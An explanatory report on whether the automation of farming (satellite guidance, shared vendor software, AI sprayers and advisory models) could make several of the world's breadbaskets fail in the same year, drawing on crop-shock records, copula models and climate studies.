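# How Automation of Agriculture Changes the Risk of Simultaneous Global Harvest Failure

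## What a simultaneous harvest failure is and how farming is being automated

A simultaneous harvest failure is a year in which several of the world's main farming regions lose a large part of their crop. Such years are rare because drought in one region usually coincides with ordinary weather in the others, and regions with poor harvests can import grain from those with good ones. Automation could change this because farms on different continents have begun to steer by the same satellites, buy from the same few machine makers and run the same software. A fault in one of these systems could affect farms on several continents at once, even if their weather was good. The harm would depend on how much of the harvest relied on the system, which week it failed and what farmers could still do without it.

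### Breadbaskets and their failure

A breadbasket is a region that produces a large share of the world's supply of a staple crop, such as the American Midwest for maize, central Brazil for soybeans, and the plains north of the Black Sea for wheat. A multiple breadbasket failure occurs when several of these regions suffer large losses in the same year, but researchers differ on how large the losses must be and what may cause them. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a yield shock in several of the main producing regions at once, without specifying a threshold or a cause. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues, 2025) defines it as losses of more than 10% caused by extreme weather. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people after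 a catastrophe, also includes joint crop failures that follow a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a loss of infrastructure, for instance through a cyberattack. A failure that begins in farm machinery would therefore not count under Wescombe and colleagues' definition, but it could count under the other two.

Wescombe and colleagues introduced the term global catastrophic food failure for a more severe event, a food shortage so large that it overwhelms the capacity of governments and markets to respond. They expect such an event to start fast, last several years and remove 5–10% or more of the global food supply. They list disruptions to trade and to farm inputs, including machinery, fertiliser and fuel, among the possible triggers. They say such disruptions could cut crop production by up to 40%, but that figure is for the loss of inputs in general and does not show how much production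 a software fault would cut.

The two thresholds roughly coincide if the affected breadbaskets grow half of the world's staples. Losing a tenth of their crop then leaves the world 5% short, which is about the level that Wescombe and colleagues begin to call catastrophic. If they grow a fifth, the same loss leaves the world 2% short, which is a more familiar kind of bad year. A technical fault would be less likely to meet the condition on duration. An error that engineers repair within a month can spoil one season's crop in the regions it reaches, but a shortage lasting years would also require something like repeated faults, low grain stocks or bad weather in the following year.

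Much of the food traded between countries comes from a few crops and a few countries. Maize, wheat, rice and soybeans supply two-thirds to three-quarters of the calories people consume, some of them through animal feed, according to the Salata Institute's *What war and climate change mean for staple food prices* (2026). Zhu, Rulli and Zhou (2026), in *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants*, converted the 2023 production and trade of these four crops into calories. The shares below are calculated from their totals.

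| Crop | Share of staple calories grown | Share of the crop that enters trade | Share of traded staple calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 43% | 12% | 34% |
| Wheat | 25% | 19% | 31% |
| Soybeans | 10% | 43% | 28% |
| Rice | 22% | 5% | 7% |

About 15% of all staple calories are traded internationally, and wheat, maize and soybeans make up 93% of that trade. *Quantifying the dynamic structural resilience of international staple food trade networks* (2025) lists the United States, Argentina and Brazil as the leading staple exporters, Australia, Russia and Ukraine as main exporters of wheat, and France as a main exporter of both wheat and maize. These seven countries and Canada export most of the staple calories traded. Miller Magazine's *OECD-FAO projects rising grain output but deeper trade dependencies* reports a projection that Russia alone will account for a quarter of wheat exports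 by 2034.

### Common-mode failure

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. For example, a hospital may have two backup generators so that one can take over if the other breaks down. If both draw on the same fuel tank, water in the tank can stop them both.

The world's breadbaskets each depend on their own rain, but shared technology gives them a common source of failure. Planting machines in Iowa and the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso work in different weather and in different months, but if they run the same control software, they have the same bugs. Statisticians cannot detect this connection in harvest records from before the software was introduced.

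### The crop calendar and the critical window

The farming calendar differs by crop and hemisphere. Farmers in the American Midwest plant maize from about mid-April to late May and harvest it from September to November. Farmers in central Brazil sow soybeans from late September, harvest them from January onwards, and often plant maize as a second crop in the same fields within days. European farmers sow most of their wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer. Australian farmers sow theirs between April and June and harvest it from October.

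Each season has critical windows, the days or weeks in which farmers must finish a job to avoid losing yield. Planting has one, and so does weeding, because young crops compete badly with weeds. Farmers may have only a few days around flowering to spray the fungicide that protects wheat ears. Ripe grain can often stand for a week or two, though the risk from wind and rain grows the longer it stands. Farmers already plan around these limits. The *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025), a Purdue University survey of dealers who sell farmers fertiliser, seed and pesticides, reports that many growers hesitate to rely on feeding a crop during the season in case field conditions delay the work. John Deere's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025) gives shrinking operating windows and scarce labour as reasons for automating, though the company has an interest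 in saying so because it sells farm machinery.

A machine fault that does no harm in a good spring can cause losses in a wet one, when fewer days are fit for planting. A hypothetical farm has 2,000 hectares to plant, planters that cover 200 hectares a day, and 14 days fit for planting. The job takes ten days, so a three-day breakdown would still leave time to finish, but a seven-day breakdown would leave 600 hectares late. If the planters lost their electronics but could still cover 160 hectares a day, planting would take twelve and a half days and still fit. In a wet spring with only ten fit days, planting at that slower speed would leave 400 hectares late, while planting at full speed would finish exactly on time.

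The date of an outage matters as much as its duration. If satellite positioning failed for two weeks in early February, fields in Iowa and Ukraine would be idle, but Brazilian farmers would be both harvesting and planting. A two-week failure in early May would coincide with maize planting in the Midwest, spring sowing in Canada and wheat sowing in Australia, but Brazil's second maize crop would already be in the ground. These staggered farming calendars protect the world against short faults, much as the distance between growing regions protects it against drought. They offer much less protection against a fault that lasts for months, or one that goes unnoticed through successive plantings and is discovered at harvest.

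### Five levels of farm automation

*Machine guidance* is the simplest level and by far the most common. A receiver on the cab gets its position from GPS or a similar satellite system, and a correction signal improves the accuracy from metres to centimetres. Older systems use a bar of lights to show the driver which way to steer, while autosteer uses a motor to turn the wheel. Sprayers can also use the position to close their nozzles over ground they have already covered, and planters can use it to stop their rows.

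The engine, hydraulics and implement still work without the satellite signal. The driver steers by eye, which is much more tiring and leaves some overlaps and gaps. Work after dark becomes harder, and so does any method that requires the machine to return to exactly the same line, such as planting into strips of soil that the farmer tilled and fertilised months before.

American farms adopted automated guidance within about twenty years. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (USDA ERS) found that 52% of midsize farms and 70% of large crop farms used autosteer in 2023, up from single digits in the early 2000s (*Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*). USDA ERS's *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era*, with data up to 2019, reports automated guidance on well over half of the area planted with maize, soybeans, winter wheat,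 cotton, sorghum and rice. Dealers in the Purdue survey estimated that it was used on 74% of the acres in their areas in 2025. Only 93 dealers gave estimates, and most of those who gave a location were in the Midwest, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The estimate has stayed between 69% and 77% since 2021, which suggests that guidance has reached most American farmers who want it.

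In *variable-rate application*, software divides a field into zones, using soil samples or the yield map from an earlier harvest, and creates a file that sets how much the spreader or planter puts down in each zone. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer's dealers applied fertiliser this way on 43% of acres, seed on 20% and pesticide on 15%. Adoption is lower for crops other than maize and soybeans. USDA ERS found yield maps, soil maps and variable-rate equipment in use on only 5–25% of the area under winter wheat, cotton, sorghum and rice. If the map is missing or the controller fails, the operator can set one rate for the whole field, as farmers did for decades. The crop still grows, but the farm wastes some fertiliser or slightly under-fertilises some patches.

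*AI sprayers and planters* adjust their work as they cross the field, without a map prepared beforehand. Deere's See & Spray system uses cameras and image recognition to find weeds as the boom passes over them, and opens only the nozzles above them. On its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Deere said that the system saves more than 50% of herbicide and is on about a third of the North American sprayers on order, nearly double the year before. More than 40% of Deere's North American planters for the 2027 model year come with advanced options, including equipment that doses starter fertiliser and a camera that monitors the furrow.

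Automation is much more common in new equipment orders than on farmed land, because sprayers and planters last for many years. Dealers surveyed by Purdue reported machine-vision weed detection on 5% of acres in 2025, up from 2% two years earlier. If a sprayer's cameras fail, it can still spray the whole field, but it then needs about twice as much herbicide. A farm that had bought half the usual quantity would have to find the rest in the same week as its neighbours. Combine harvesters are also being automated, with software that sets the ground speed and adjusts the threshing. If that software is off, a driver who has learned how can make the adjustments by hand.

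Driverless machines are still rare in field crops. The Purdue survey found autonomous grain carts in use at harvest on 5% of acres, robotic harvesting functions on 4% and weeding robots on 2%. Drones apply inputs on 8%. If the automation fails, someone can still drive a tractor that has a cab, but a machine built without one stops. Even with a cab, the weak point is finding a driver, because saving labour is one of the main reasons farmers give USDA ERS for adopting precision equipment. A farm that has let its drivers go cannot call them back for a critical fortnight, especially when every farm in the district is looking for drivers too.

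With *AI forecasts and advice*, a model recommends which seed to buy, when to plant or how much nitrogen to apply, but doesn't control any machinery. Dealers surveyed by Purdue estimated that data-analysis services are used on 31% of acres. In 2025, 38% of dealers said that data pooled from many farms had a major influence on nitrogen decisions, whereas in 2017 only around 10% saw a major influence on any decision they were asked about. If the service goes offline, every machine still runs and the farmer falls back on experience, a neighbour or last year's plan. Bad advice is harder to notice than an outage, because the service still appears to be working.

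The present levels of automation are fairly reassuring. Guidance, the technology used on most of the land, has a good fallback (a way of doing the work, perhaps more slowly, when the automated system is unavailable). The machines with the poorest fallback cover a few per cent of that land. Deere's order book suggests that the intermediate levels of automation, which are still uncommon, will soon spread.

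### What "engaged acres" measure

Deere's own count of its reach is much larger than any of these figures. In August 2026 the company reported more than 520 million engaged acres (about 210 million hectares, or some 13% of the world's cropland), more than 190 million highly engaged acres and nearly 1.2 million connected machines. The engaged acres are not a measure of the area that Deere's computers run.

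The footnotes to the 2025 report define an acre as engaged if the John Deere Operations Center, the company's online farm management system, has a record of at least one operation on it in the past twelve months. A single pass of a combine that uploads its yield map is enough, and the platform need not have steered, timed or decided anything. Highly engaged acres come closer to showing dependence, because the farmer has documented several steps of production and used the digital tools for several activities during the year. They cover roughly 5% of world cropland. They are also growing faster than engaged acres as a whole. The 2025 report listed 147 million highly engaged acres out of nearly 500 million engaged acres, and Deere's target for 2030 is 600 million engaged acres, half of them highly engaged.

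The relevant measure for a joint failure is the exposed share, the fraction of a region's output grown on farms that depend on a given system. Engaged acres can overstate or understate this share. They include farms that would barely be affected if the platform went down for a month, but omit farms that steer by satellite every day without uploading data, as well as everyone who drives another maker's machines.

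Exposure is also very uneven across the world. The large grain farms of the United States, Canada, Brazil, Australia and much of Europe use big machines and few workers, and automation pays on farms like these. But smallholders run about 475 million of the world's roughly 570 million farms, and many of those who grow rice in Asia or maize in Africa work by hand, with animals or with small tractors that have no receiver. Even in the United States, USDA ERS found that small family farms had the lowest adoption of every precision technology.

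A satellite or software fault would therefore spare much of the world's rice but affect wheat, maize and soybeans in the countries that export them. This would limit the loss of total calories, but it would protect countries that depend on imports much less, because the exposed crops are the ones they buy.

### The layers that farms share

Farms that have nothing else in common may depend on the same systems at six points. A single fault would spread further at some of these points than at others.

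- Satellite positioning reaches everywhere. GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou each cover the whole globe, and many receivers can use more than one of them.
- Correction signals come from a nearby base station, from a network of stations across a region or from a satellite that serves a continent. The machine maker often sells the signal, so farms with the same brand of tractor tend to share it.
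- Mobile and satellite links connect the machine to everything outside the field. A mobile network fails by district or by country, a satellite internet service possibly across several countries.
- The vendor's cloud stores field boundaries, work records and the maps for variable-rate work. The Purdue dealers put cloud storage on 43% of acres in 2025, against 14% in 2017.
- Software updates deliver the same code to every machine of a given type, sometimes within days, whichever continent it stands on.
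- Weather and crop models stand behind much of the advice. Many advisory products carry different names and draw on the same few public weather forecasts, so farmers who have chosen different suppliers may still receive the same error.

A machine can keep working after losing some of these. A tractor that has a good satellite signal but no mobile link will still steer accurately if its correction signal comes by satellite, but much less accurately if the correction comes over the mobile network. The tractor's maker chose the source of the correction when it designed the system, and the farmer may not learn that the tractor depends on the mobile network until the network fails.

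### An early catalogue of the risks

In 2022, researchers published an early catalogue of the risks of AI in farming in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and summarized it for general readers in The Conversation. They sort the risks into three classes. One concerns data. Farm records are hard to find and combine, and they cover wheat, rice and maize far better than cassava or sorghum, so advice based on them may serve the poorest growers badly. Another concerns the design and early adoption of the models. The models may be optimized for yield in ways that harm soil and water, and their benefits may go mainly to farms that are already large.

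Only the remaining class, the risks of deployment at scale, bears on simultaneous failure. The researchers expect commercial farms to come to rely on a few common platforms, which would become central points of failure. An attacker could shut down the robots that watch for weeds, or tamper with sprayers and harvesters. An accident could do similar damage. If the same algorithms irrigate and fertilise one crop over a vast area, a badly calibrated sensor or an error in the model could over-fertilise all of it and cause large-scale crop failure.

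The catalogue relies on these events being plausible. It gives no probabilities for them and no estimates of how many tonnes of crops would be lost in each. Its choice of shared component also looks doubtful. The platforms it names, TensorFlow and PyTorch, are code libraries for building machine-learning models, and a finished model can keep running inside a sprayer whatever happens to the library's publisher. A security hole in the library is a real concern, but a single fault seems more likely to stop many machines in the same week if it occurs in the correction signal, the vendor's cloud or the update channel. The researchers' main technical remedy is to test new systems in "digital sandboxes", supervised test farms where ethical hackers and ecologists can look for problems before a wider release. Such trials would catch errors present during testing, but not those introduced by later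 updates.

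## How often harvests already fail together

Estimating the risk that automation adds requires knowing how often harvests already fail together. Individual countries often lose a large part of their harvest, but the world as a whole has rarely lost more than a few per cent. However, weather studies have found that damaging conditions now strike several breadbaskets at once more often than they did fifty years ago.

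### World harvests since 1961

Jehn and colleagues measured crop shortfalls in 197 countries from 1961 to 2023. They took production figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) for the main cereals, oil crops, sugar crops, roots, fruit and vegetables, and converted everything to calories. They counted crops grown for animals in full, assuming that people would eat most of them in a famine.

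Because world output has grown for decades, a shortfall has to be measured against the harvest expected for that year. Jehn and colleagues estimated the expected harvest with a Savitzky-Golay filter, a standard smoothing method. For each year, the filter fits a cubic curve to the fifteen years centred on it and takes the curve's value in the middle. The shock is the percentage by which the actual harvest fell below that value. They counted it only if the harvest was also smaller than the year before, because a sudden jump in later harvests can lift the curve above the actual harvest even in a year when output grew.

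This method works well for sudden losses that last a season, but several poor years in a row lower the curve, so part of a long decline looks like the normal trend. Changing the window to seven or 21 years made the shocks in the United States slightly smaller or larger, but the same three years remained the worst.

The worst shock in each country averaged 29%. Botswana's reached 80% and Zimbabwe's 70%, while most countries in Asia and central Europe never lost more than 5–15%. Drought was the most common cause. Large shocks become much rarer as the area grows:

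| Area | Size of shortfall | How often, 1961–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A country | More than 5% | About 2,800 times, or some 44 countries a year |
| A continent | 5% or more | 51 times |
| The world | More than 3% | About one year in ten |
| The world | More than 5% | Once |

The only global shock above 5% came in 1988, when a drought in the United States left world production just over 5.5% below trend. The country grew about a fifth of the world's crop calories, and its production fell by 29% that year. That loss was nearly 6% of the world total, slightly more than the entire shortfall, so production in the rest of the world was about normal overall. In the 63-year record, no combination of failures in several breadbaskets reduced world production by as much as this single failure did.

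Combining all crops into one total hides worse years for individual crops. *Synchronizing food production can have disastrous effects*, an article in The Conversation by the researchers Zia Mehrabi and Navin Ramankutty, lists falls in world production of 20% for maize in 1983, 14% for soybeans in 1976 and 8% for rice in 2002. A country that imports mainly maize has more reason to worry about the maize figure than about the calorie total.

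### Why regional losses usually cancel

Jehn and colleagues also compared each country's good and bad years with those of the rest of the world. They first subtracted the country's own harvest from the world total, so that a large producer's harvest would not be compared partly with itself. Europe, North America, China and India tend to have good and bad years when the rest of the world does. Most of Africa, parts of the Middle East, Central Asia and northern South America tend to do well when the rest of the world does badly.

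This second group steadies the world's supply, but it may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Brazil is the group's most important exporter, and its harvests moved opposite to the rest of the world's over the whole period but in the same direction from 2003 to 2023. Some of the other countries in the group had their worst harvests because of wars or economic crises that happened to fall in good years elsewhere, and nobody can rely on that coincidence to recur.

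Large climate patterns explain some of the rest. Anderson, Baethgen and colleagues (2023), in *Climate variability and simultaneous breadbasket yield shocks*, collected maize and wheat yields from 25 countries, some dating back to 1900. They found that El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to raise maize yields in the American Midwest and south-eastern South America and lower them in South Africa, India and northern China. El Niño leaves the chance of a joint maize failure in North America and northern China about the same, because its effects in the two regions offset each other.

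The North Atlantic Oscillation, a shifting difference in air pressure across the North Atlantic, moves wheat yields in the same direction in every breadbasket where Anderson and colleagues found a significant effect. Because these effects don't offset one another as El Niño's do, the oscillation changes the number of wheat breadbaskets that fail together more than El Niño does, although it affects only the northern hemisphere.

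Failures in several regions at once are also more common than the calorie record suggests. Anderson and colleagues divided the main growing areas into nine breadbaskets for maize and nine for wheat, and counted a major shock when a breadbasket's yield fell at least 10% below trend. From 1930 to 2017, three or more maize breadbaskets had a major shock in about 10% of years, and three or more wheat breadbaskets in about 18%. Five or more had one in only one year for maize (1.1%) and two years for wheat (2.3%), so these last percentages are very rough guides to the future.

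Three wheat breadbaskets fail together every five or six years, but the loss to the world can be modest. The nine wheat regions grow 58% of the world's crop. If each grew the same amount, a 10% loss in three of them would reduce the world's wheat harvest by about 2%, before counting any good harvests elsewhere.

Jehn and colleagues warn that this buffer works only if the cause of the failure is not global. Their data contain no example of a global cause, but the Second World War is a rough example. Food available per person worldwide fell by an estimated 5–12% between the start and end of the war, and many European countries lost 20–40% of their production.

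### How a copula joins regional risks

Sixty or even ninety years of harvests cannot show directly how often an event that comes once a century will occur. Researchers can estimate the odds with a copula, a mathematical function that combines the separate risks of several regions into a joint one. For two regions with yields X and Y, it works like this:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

F(x) is the chance that the first region's yield is x or lower, G(y) is the chance that the second region's yield is y or lower, and C is the copula. If each region has a 25% chance of a poor year, the chance that both have one is 6.25% if they are independent and 25% if their poor years always coincide. The copula gives the chance for a particular pair of regions, based on how their good and bad years have coincided in the past.

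Families of copulas differ in how they represent extreme years. In some, two regions' harvests are linked about equally in all conditions. In others, the link is weak in ordinary years and strong in the worst ones, a pattern called tail dependence. A single correlation figure cannot distinguish these cases, although the second is far more dangerous.

A single function rarely describes every relationship among six or seven regions well. A vine copula models the regions in pairs, starting with the most closely related and then adding any connection that remains between the others after accounting for those links. Researchers can then use the model to simulate thousands of years and count how many regions have a bad harvest in each.

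Gaupp, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure*, applied this method to weather in the major growing regions. For each crop and region, they chose one to three weather measures that past studies and their own data linked to yields. For maize, they used the number of days above 29°C in the United States, rainfall from November to February in Brazil, and rainfall and average temperature in Europe. They then fitted a line between weather and yield in each state or province, and set a threshold at the weather that corresponded to the 25th percentile of yields. They modelled the dependence between regions with a vine copula and compared 1967–1990 with 1991–2012.

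The table gives the yearly chance that every breadbasket for a crop was past its threshold.

| Crop | Breadbaskets | Share of world crop, 2012 | 1967–1990 | 1991–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 7 | 56% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Maize | 6 | 56% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Soybeans | 5 | 73% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Rice | 3 | 38% | 21.2% | 11.8% |

The chance of simultaneous maize failures rose from about once in 125 years to once in 90, and the chance for wheat quadrupled. The chance for rice was much higher to begin with, partly because only three regions have to fail together, but it fell, mainly because changes in sunlight favoured the crop.

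A breadbasket past its threshold has had unfavourable weather, which is much less severe than losing its harvest. In an average year after 1990, four of the seven wheat breadbaskets were past their thresholds. Gaupp and colleagues calculated that bad weather in all six maize breadbaskets would reduce production by at least 25.9 million tonnes, less than half of the 55.9 million tonnes of maize the world lost in 1988. The 1.1% is therefore the chance of bad weather in all six, which might or might not cause a larger loss than one severe American drought. The risk is more serious for soybeans, because the minimum loss of about 12.6 million tonnes would exceed the 7.2 million lost in 1988/89, one of the largest soybean shocks on record.

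Gaupp and colleagues found no significant change in the connections between regions from the first period to the second, which is the study's most useful result for judging automation. Bad weather became more likely to strike all the regions together only because it became more common within them. For maize, the connections slightly lowered the risk, since the model gave fewer years with bad weather in five or six regions than it would have if the regions had been independent.

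Weather can synchronise much faster within a region. The chance that all nine of China's main soybean provinces would have too many hot days in the same year rose from 1.2% to 18.4%. A large breadbasket has some protection because bad weather is less likely to hit all of it at once, but it can lose that protection in a few decades.

### More dangerous weather, steadier harvests

Mehrabi and Ramankutty (2019), in *Synchronized failure of global crop production*, found that the tendency of production in different places to rise and fall together had declined in recent decades for both maize and soybeans, which made the world supply of each more stable. Anderson and colleagues likewise found fewer joint shocks to maize and wheat in 1975–2017 than in 1931–1975, even though damaging weather became more frequent in the breadbaskets, especially after 2000.

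These results are compatible with those of Gaupp and colleagues, because bad years can become more frequent without harvests becoming more synchronised between regions. If two independent regions each have bad weather one year in five, both have it in the same year one year in 25. If warming makes bad weather in each region more frequent, at one year in four, both have it one year in 16, even though the regions are still independent.

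Farmers have also reduced the damage that a given spell of bad weather does. Irrigation helped, but Anderson and colleagues' data suggest that it explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers excluded northern China and India, where the irrigated area had changed most, major joint shocks still declined. Only the result for smaller wheat shocks depended on those regions. Better seed, fertiliser and pest control may account for much of the rest, but the researchers had no century-long records of farm management to test this.

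Changes in where crops grow may also have reduced joint shocks. Soybean farming has expanded greatly in Brazil and Argentina, where the growing season is about six months apart from that of the United States. But relocation cannot fully explain the decline for maize and wheat, because Anderson and colleagues found the same decline when they held each region's crop area fixed at its recent level.

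The evidence for wheat is less settled. *Larger-scale ocean-atmospheric patterns drive synergistic variability and world-wide volatility of wheat yields* reports that synchronised losses in wheat-growing countries became more frequent over the last two decades it covers, and links them to warmer oceans. This finding and Anderson and colleagues' could both be right if, over their longer comparison, a calm period in the late twentieth century outweighs a recent deterioration.

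Mehrabi and Ramankutty also found that bad years for one staple increasingly coincided with bad years for the others, which made the world's total supply of calories less stable. They do not know how much of the change came from climate and how much from markets or farming practices. Shared machinery could add to the trend, because a farm may use the same tractor and guidance system for its maize, soybeans and wheat.

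They then estimated that if every growing area had its bad year at once, world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by between 17% and 34%, roughly three to six times the record shock to total calories. This scenario is hypothetical and has no probability attached, but it indicates roughly how much the world gains from having its bad harvests at different times.

Mehrabi and Ramankutty calculate in The Conversation that to make up for losing that benefit, breadbaskets would have to raise their average production three to five times over, or farmers everywhere would have to cut the variation in their harvests by a factor of ten. No plausible improvement in seed or irrigation comes close to either. Avoiding synchronised harvests is much more realistic, but governments rarely consider synchrony when they judge a farm technology by its effect on individual farms. Mehrabi and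 Ramankutty found periods, such as 1961–1968 for soybeans, in which local harvests became steadier while the world total became less steady.

### What warming could do to the odds

Past stability may not last. *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) examines the six main maize regions: Argentina, Brazil, China, Europe, India and the United States. It uses six climate models that each simulated the same future many times with different natural variation, which provided enough simulated years to estimate the odds of very rare events.

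In one modeling study, a drought means unusually dry surface soil, and a record-shattering drought is a year in which the share of the world's maize area in drought exceeds the previous record by at least 5%. The chance of at least one such year between 2026 and 2099 is 52% under a middle path for greenhouse gas emissions and 60% under a high path. Estimates vary widely between models, from 32% to 80% for the middle path and from 32% to 100% for the high one. By 2055 the chance exceeds 28%, compared with about 3% if soils had no long-term drying trend.

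Under the middle path, about 73% of these global records involve no record-shattering drought in any single region, and only about 2% involve two or more. They usually occur when several regions have moderately extreme droughts at the same time, each among the worst fifth of the preceding thirty years. The 73% falls to about 42% under a stricter definition of how dry the soil must be to count as drought. Even so, local records are a poor warning of a global one. A government could judge its own drought manageable without noticing that several other exporters were in the same position.

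Long-term drying in Brazil, Europe and the United States drives most of the increase, while Argentina, China and India contribute little. Many of the most automated farms are in the three drying regions. These breadbaskets may therefore be increasingly exposed to both drought and technical faults.

The size of the climate risk is very uncertain. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 models of a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. In ten of them, drought in the breadbaskets became much more frequent than the average projection for 4°C of warming. In many others, drought frequency barely changed. Limiting warming would still help on average. *Increasing risks of multiple breadbasket failure* (2019) estimates that holding warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C would reduce the risk of simultaneous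 crop failure by 26% for maize, 28% for wheat and 19% for soybeans.

*Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions* (Tabari and Hosseinzadehtalaei, 2026) projects that under very high emissions, about 98% of breadbasket cropland will be more exposed to combined heat and drought by the end of the century. The paper does not estimate how much grain would be lost.

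*Climate change is making rollercoaster harvests the new normal*, from the University of British Columbia, describes a 2025 study led by Jonathan Proctor. For each degree of warming, the year-to-year variability of yields rises by an estimated 7% for maize, 10% for sorghum and 19% for soybeans. Dry soil lets the air above it heat up faster, and the heat dries the soil further, so heat and drought increasingly arrive together.

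Even changes of this size make rare failures much more common. With 2°C of warming above today's climate, a maize failure that used to come once a century would come every 49 years, and a soybean failure that rare would come every 25. The maize figure is about what a bell curve would give, since making the typical swing 14% wider raises the yearly chance of such a loss from 1% to about 2%. The study does not estimate how often different regions would fail together, but larger swings in each region would make the world total less stable unless the regions also began to offset each other more.

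### Why models underestimate joint low yields

Climate models may also miss part of the risk of simultaneous harvest failure. In the northern hemisphere, the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, connects the weather in distant breadbaskets. It sometimes bends into large, nearly still waves that leave some regions hot and dry and others wet. Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues (2023) studied patterns with five and seven waves around the hemisphere in *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated*.

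Between 1960 and 2014, 15 years had more than one strong seven-wave event. In six of those years (40%), combined maize and wheat yields were below trend in both North America and western Europe. The same was true in five of the 20 years with no such event (25%). Joint low yields were thus 1.6 times as likely in the years with multiple events. The comparison rests on few years and counts any below-trend yield as low, so it is a poor guide to the chance of a disaster.

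Kornhuber and colleagues then tested whether climate models reproduced these events. The models reproduced the winds well, with a correlation of 0.89 between simulated and observed patterns for the seven-wave events. The correlation was only 0.35 for temperature near the ground and even lower for rainfall. When the researchers fed the simulated weather into a crop model, the average yield loss across the regions almost disappeared, although real harvests had fallen by about 3%.

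To find the source of the error, they ran the same crop model with observed weather. The results came much closer to real harvests in North America, eastern Europe and India, but remained poor in East Asia and western Europe. Most of the error in the first three regions therefore came from the climate models' simulated weather at ground level. The models were better at predicting which regions would have low yields together than how low those yields would be.

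This makes it risky to treat projections of joint crop losses as upper limits, but it does not show that jet-stream waves will cause more joint failures in future. Kornhuber and colleagues found no consistent increase in the waves' strength, and the four climate models they used to project future harvests disagreed about how often low yields would coincide.

### Causes missing from the models

Ray, Gerber and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Climate variation explains a third of global crop yield variability* that weather explains 32–39% of the variation in harvests worldwide, and more than 60% in large parts of the breadbaskets. The rest includes the effects of pests, prices, policy, the supply of inputs and errors in the statistics. If these vary separately from one country to the next, they largely cancel out in the global total, as regional droughts do, but they become a global danger when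 many countries share them.

Ahvo, Heino and colleagues (2023), in *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*, modelled one such shared cause, a shortage of farm inputs. If the supply of every input they studied fell by half, world maize production could drop by up to 26% and wheat by up to 21%, with the heaviest losses in the high-yielding breadbaskets. An input shock of that size would be far larger than any global one since 1961, but the researchers did not estimate its likelihood.

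None of these studies accounts for shared technology. Gaupp and colleagues modelled weather alone, and Li and colleagues modelled soil moisture. Jehn and colleagues sorted each country's worst harvest by cause into eight categories, including drought, war, economic crisis and bad policy, but had no category for failures of machines or software. They probably did not need one, since their results show no sign that such a failure caused any country's worst harvest.

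Adding technology to a copula model would require a different change from adding a warmer climate. Up to 2012, warming mainly altered the chance of bad weather within each region and left the connections between regions largely unchanged. A fault in a shared system would alter those connections, almost entirely in the tail, because the system would work normally in most years and the harvests would look independent. Past records do not contain this connection, so researchers would have to add it using estimates of how often the system fails, the exposed share in each region and the loss on the affected farms.

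The historical record helps in judging how much a fault of a given size would matter. A fault that cut the world's crop calories by 2% would be hard to notice in an ordinary year, because production can easily vary that much anyway. Jehn and colleagues point out that a global shock would come on top of this variation. In the one year in ten when production is already more than 3% below trend, the same fault would bring the total loss close to or beyond the 1988 record.

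## How shared systems change the odds of a joint failure

Shared technology can link harvests slightly every year, for example when farms on several continents follow the same slightly wrong advice. It can also work well for decades and then fail everywhere in one season. Statisticians describe the slight yearly link with a correlation, while reliability engineers treat the rare failure as a separate event with its own probability. The choice of method matters because a fault that could ruin the world's harvest may barely change the correlation.

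### What a small correlation does to the world harvest

Suppose n regions grow equal amounts of a crop. Each region's yield varies around its trend with a standard deviation of σ, so if the variation follows a bell curve, the yield falls within σ of the trend in about two years out of three. The correlation between yields in any two regions is ρ.

Zampieri, Weissteiner and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating resilience of annual crop production systems*, start from the standard rule for adding two harvests:

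variance of the total = variance of the first + variance of the second + 2 × covariance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance of two equal regions is ρσ². Adding n regions gives n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the variance of the total is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, and taking the square root gives

world deviation = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

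The table applies this to eight regions with a deviation of 10% each. The last column assumes a bell curve.

| Correlation | World deviation | Equivalent number of independent regions | Chance that the world falls more than 10% short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 8 | Once in 430 years |
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 4.7 | Once in 66 years |
| 0.3 | 6.2% | 2.6 | Once in 18 years |

The third column is based on a measure of resilience that Zampieri and colleagues propose, the square of the average harvest divided by the variance of the harvest. Combining N equal, uncorrelated crops multiplies this measure by N, while combining perfectly correlated crops leaves it unchanged. A correlation of 0.3 therefore removes most of the benefit of having eight regions. Adding more regions would help little because it shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/n part of the formula, and even with a thousand regions the standard deviation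 of the world harvest would be 5.5%.

These invented regions are more volatile than the real ones. World calorie production has fallen more than 3% below trend in about one year in ten, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3% if the variation follows a bell curve.

Correlations that look negligible between small areas can become large between big ones. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, compared crop insurance payments in US counties from 1980 to 2008. The correlation between two randomly chosen counties averaged 0.13, but between the totals of two separate groups of 100 counties it averaged 0.88. Within a large group, local luck mostly averages out, leaving the influences that all the counties share.

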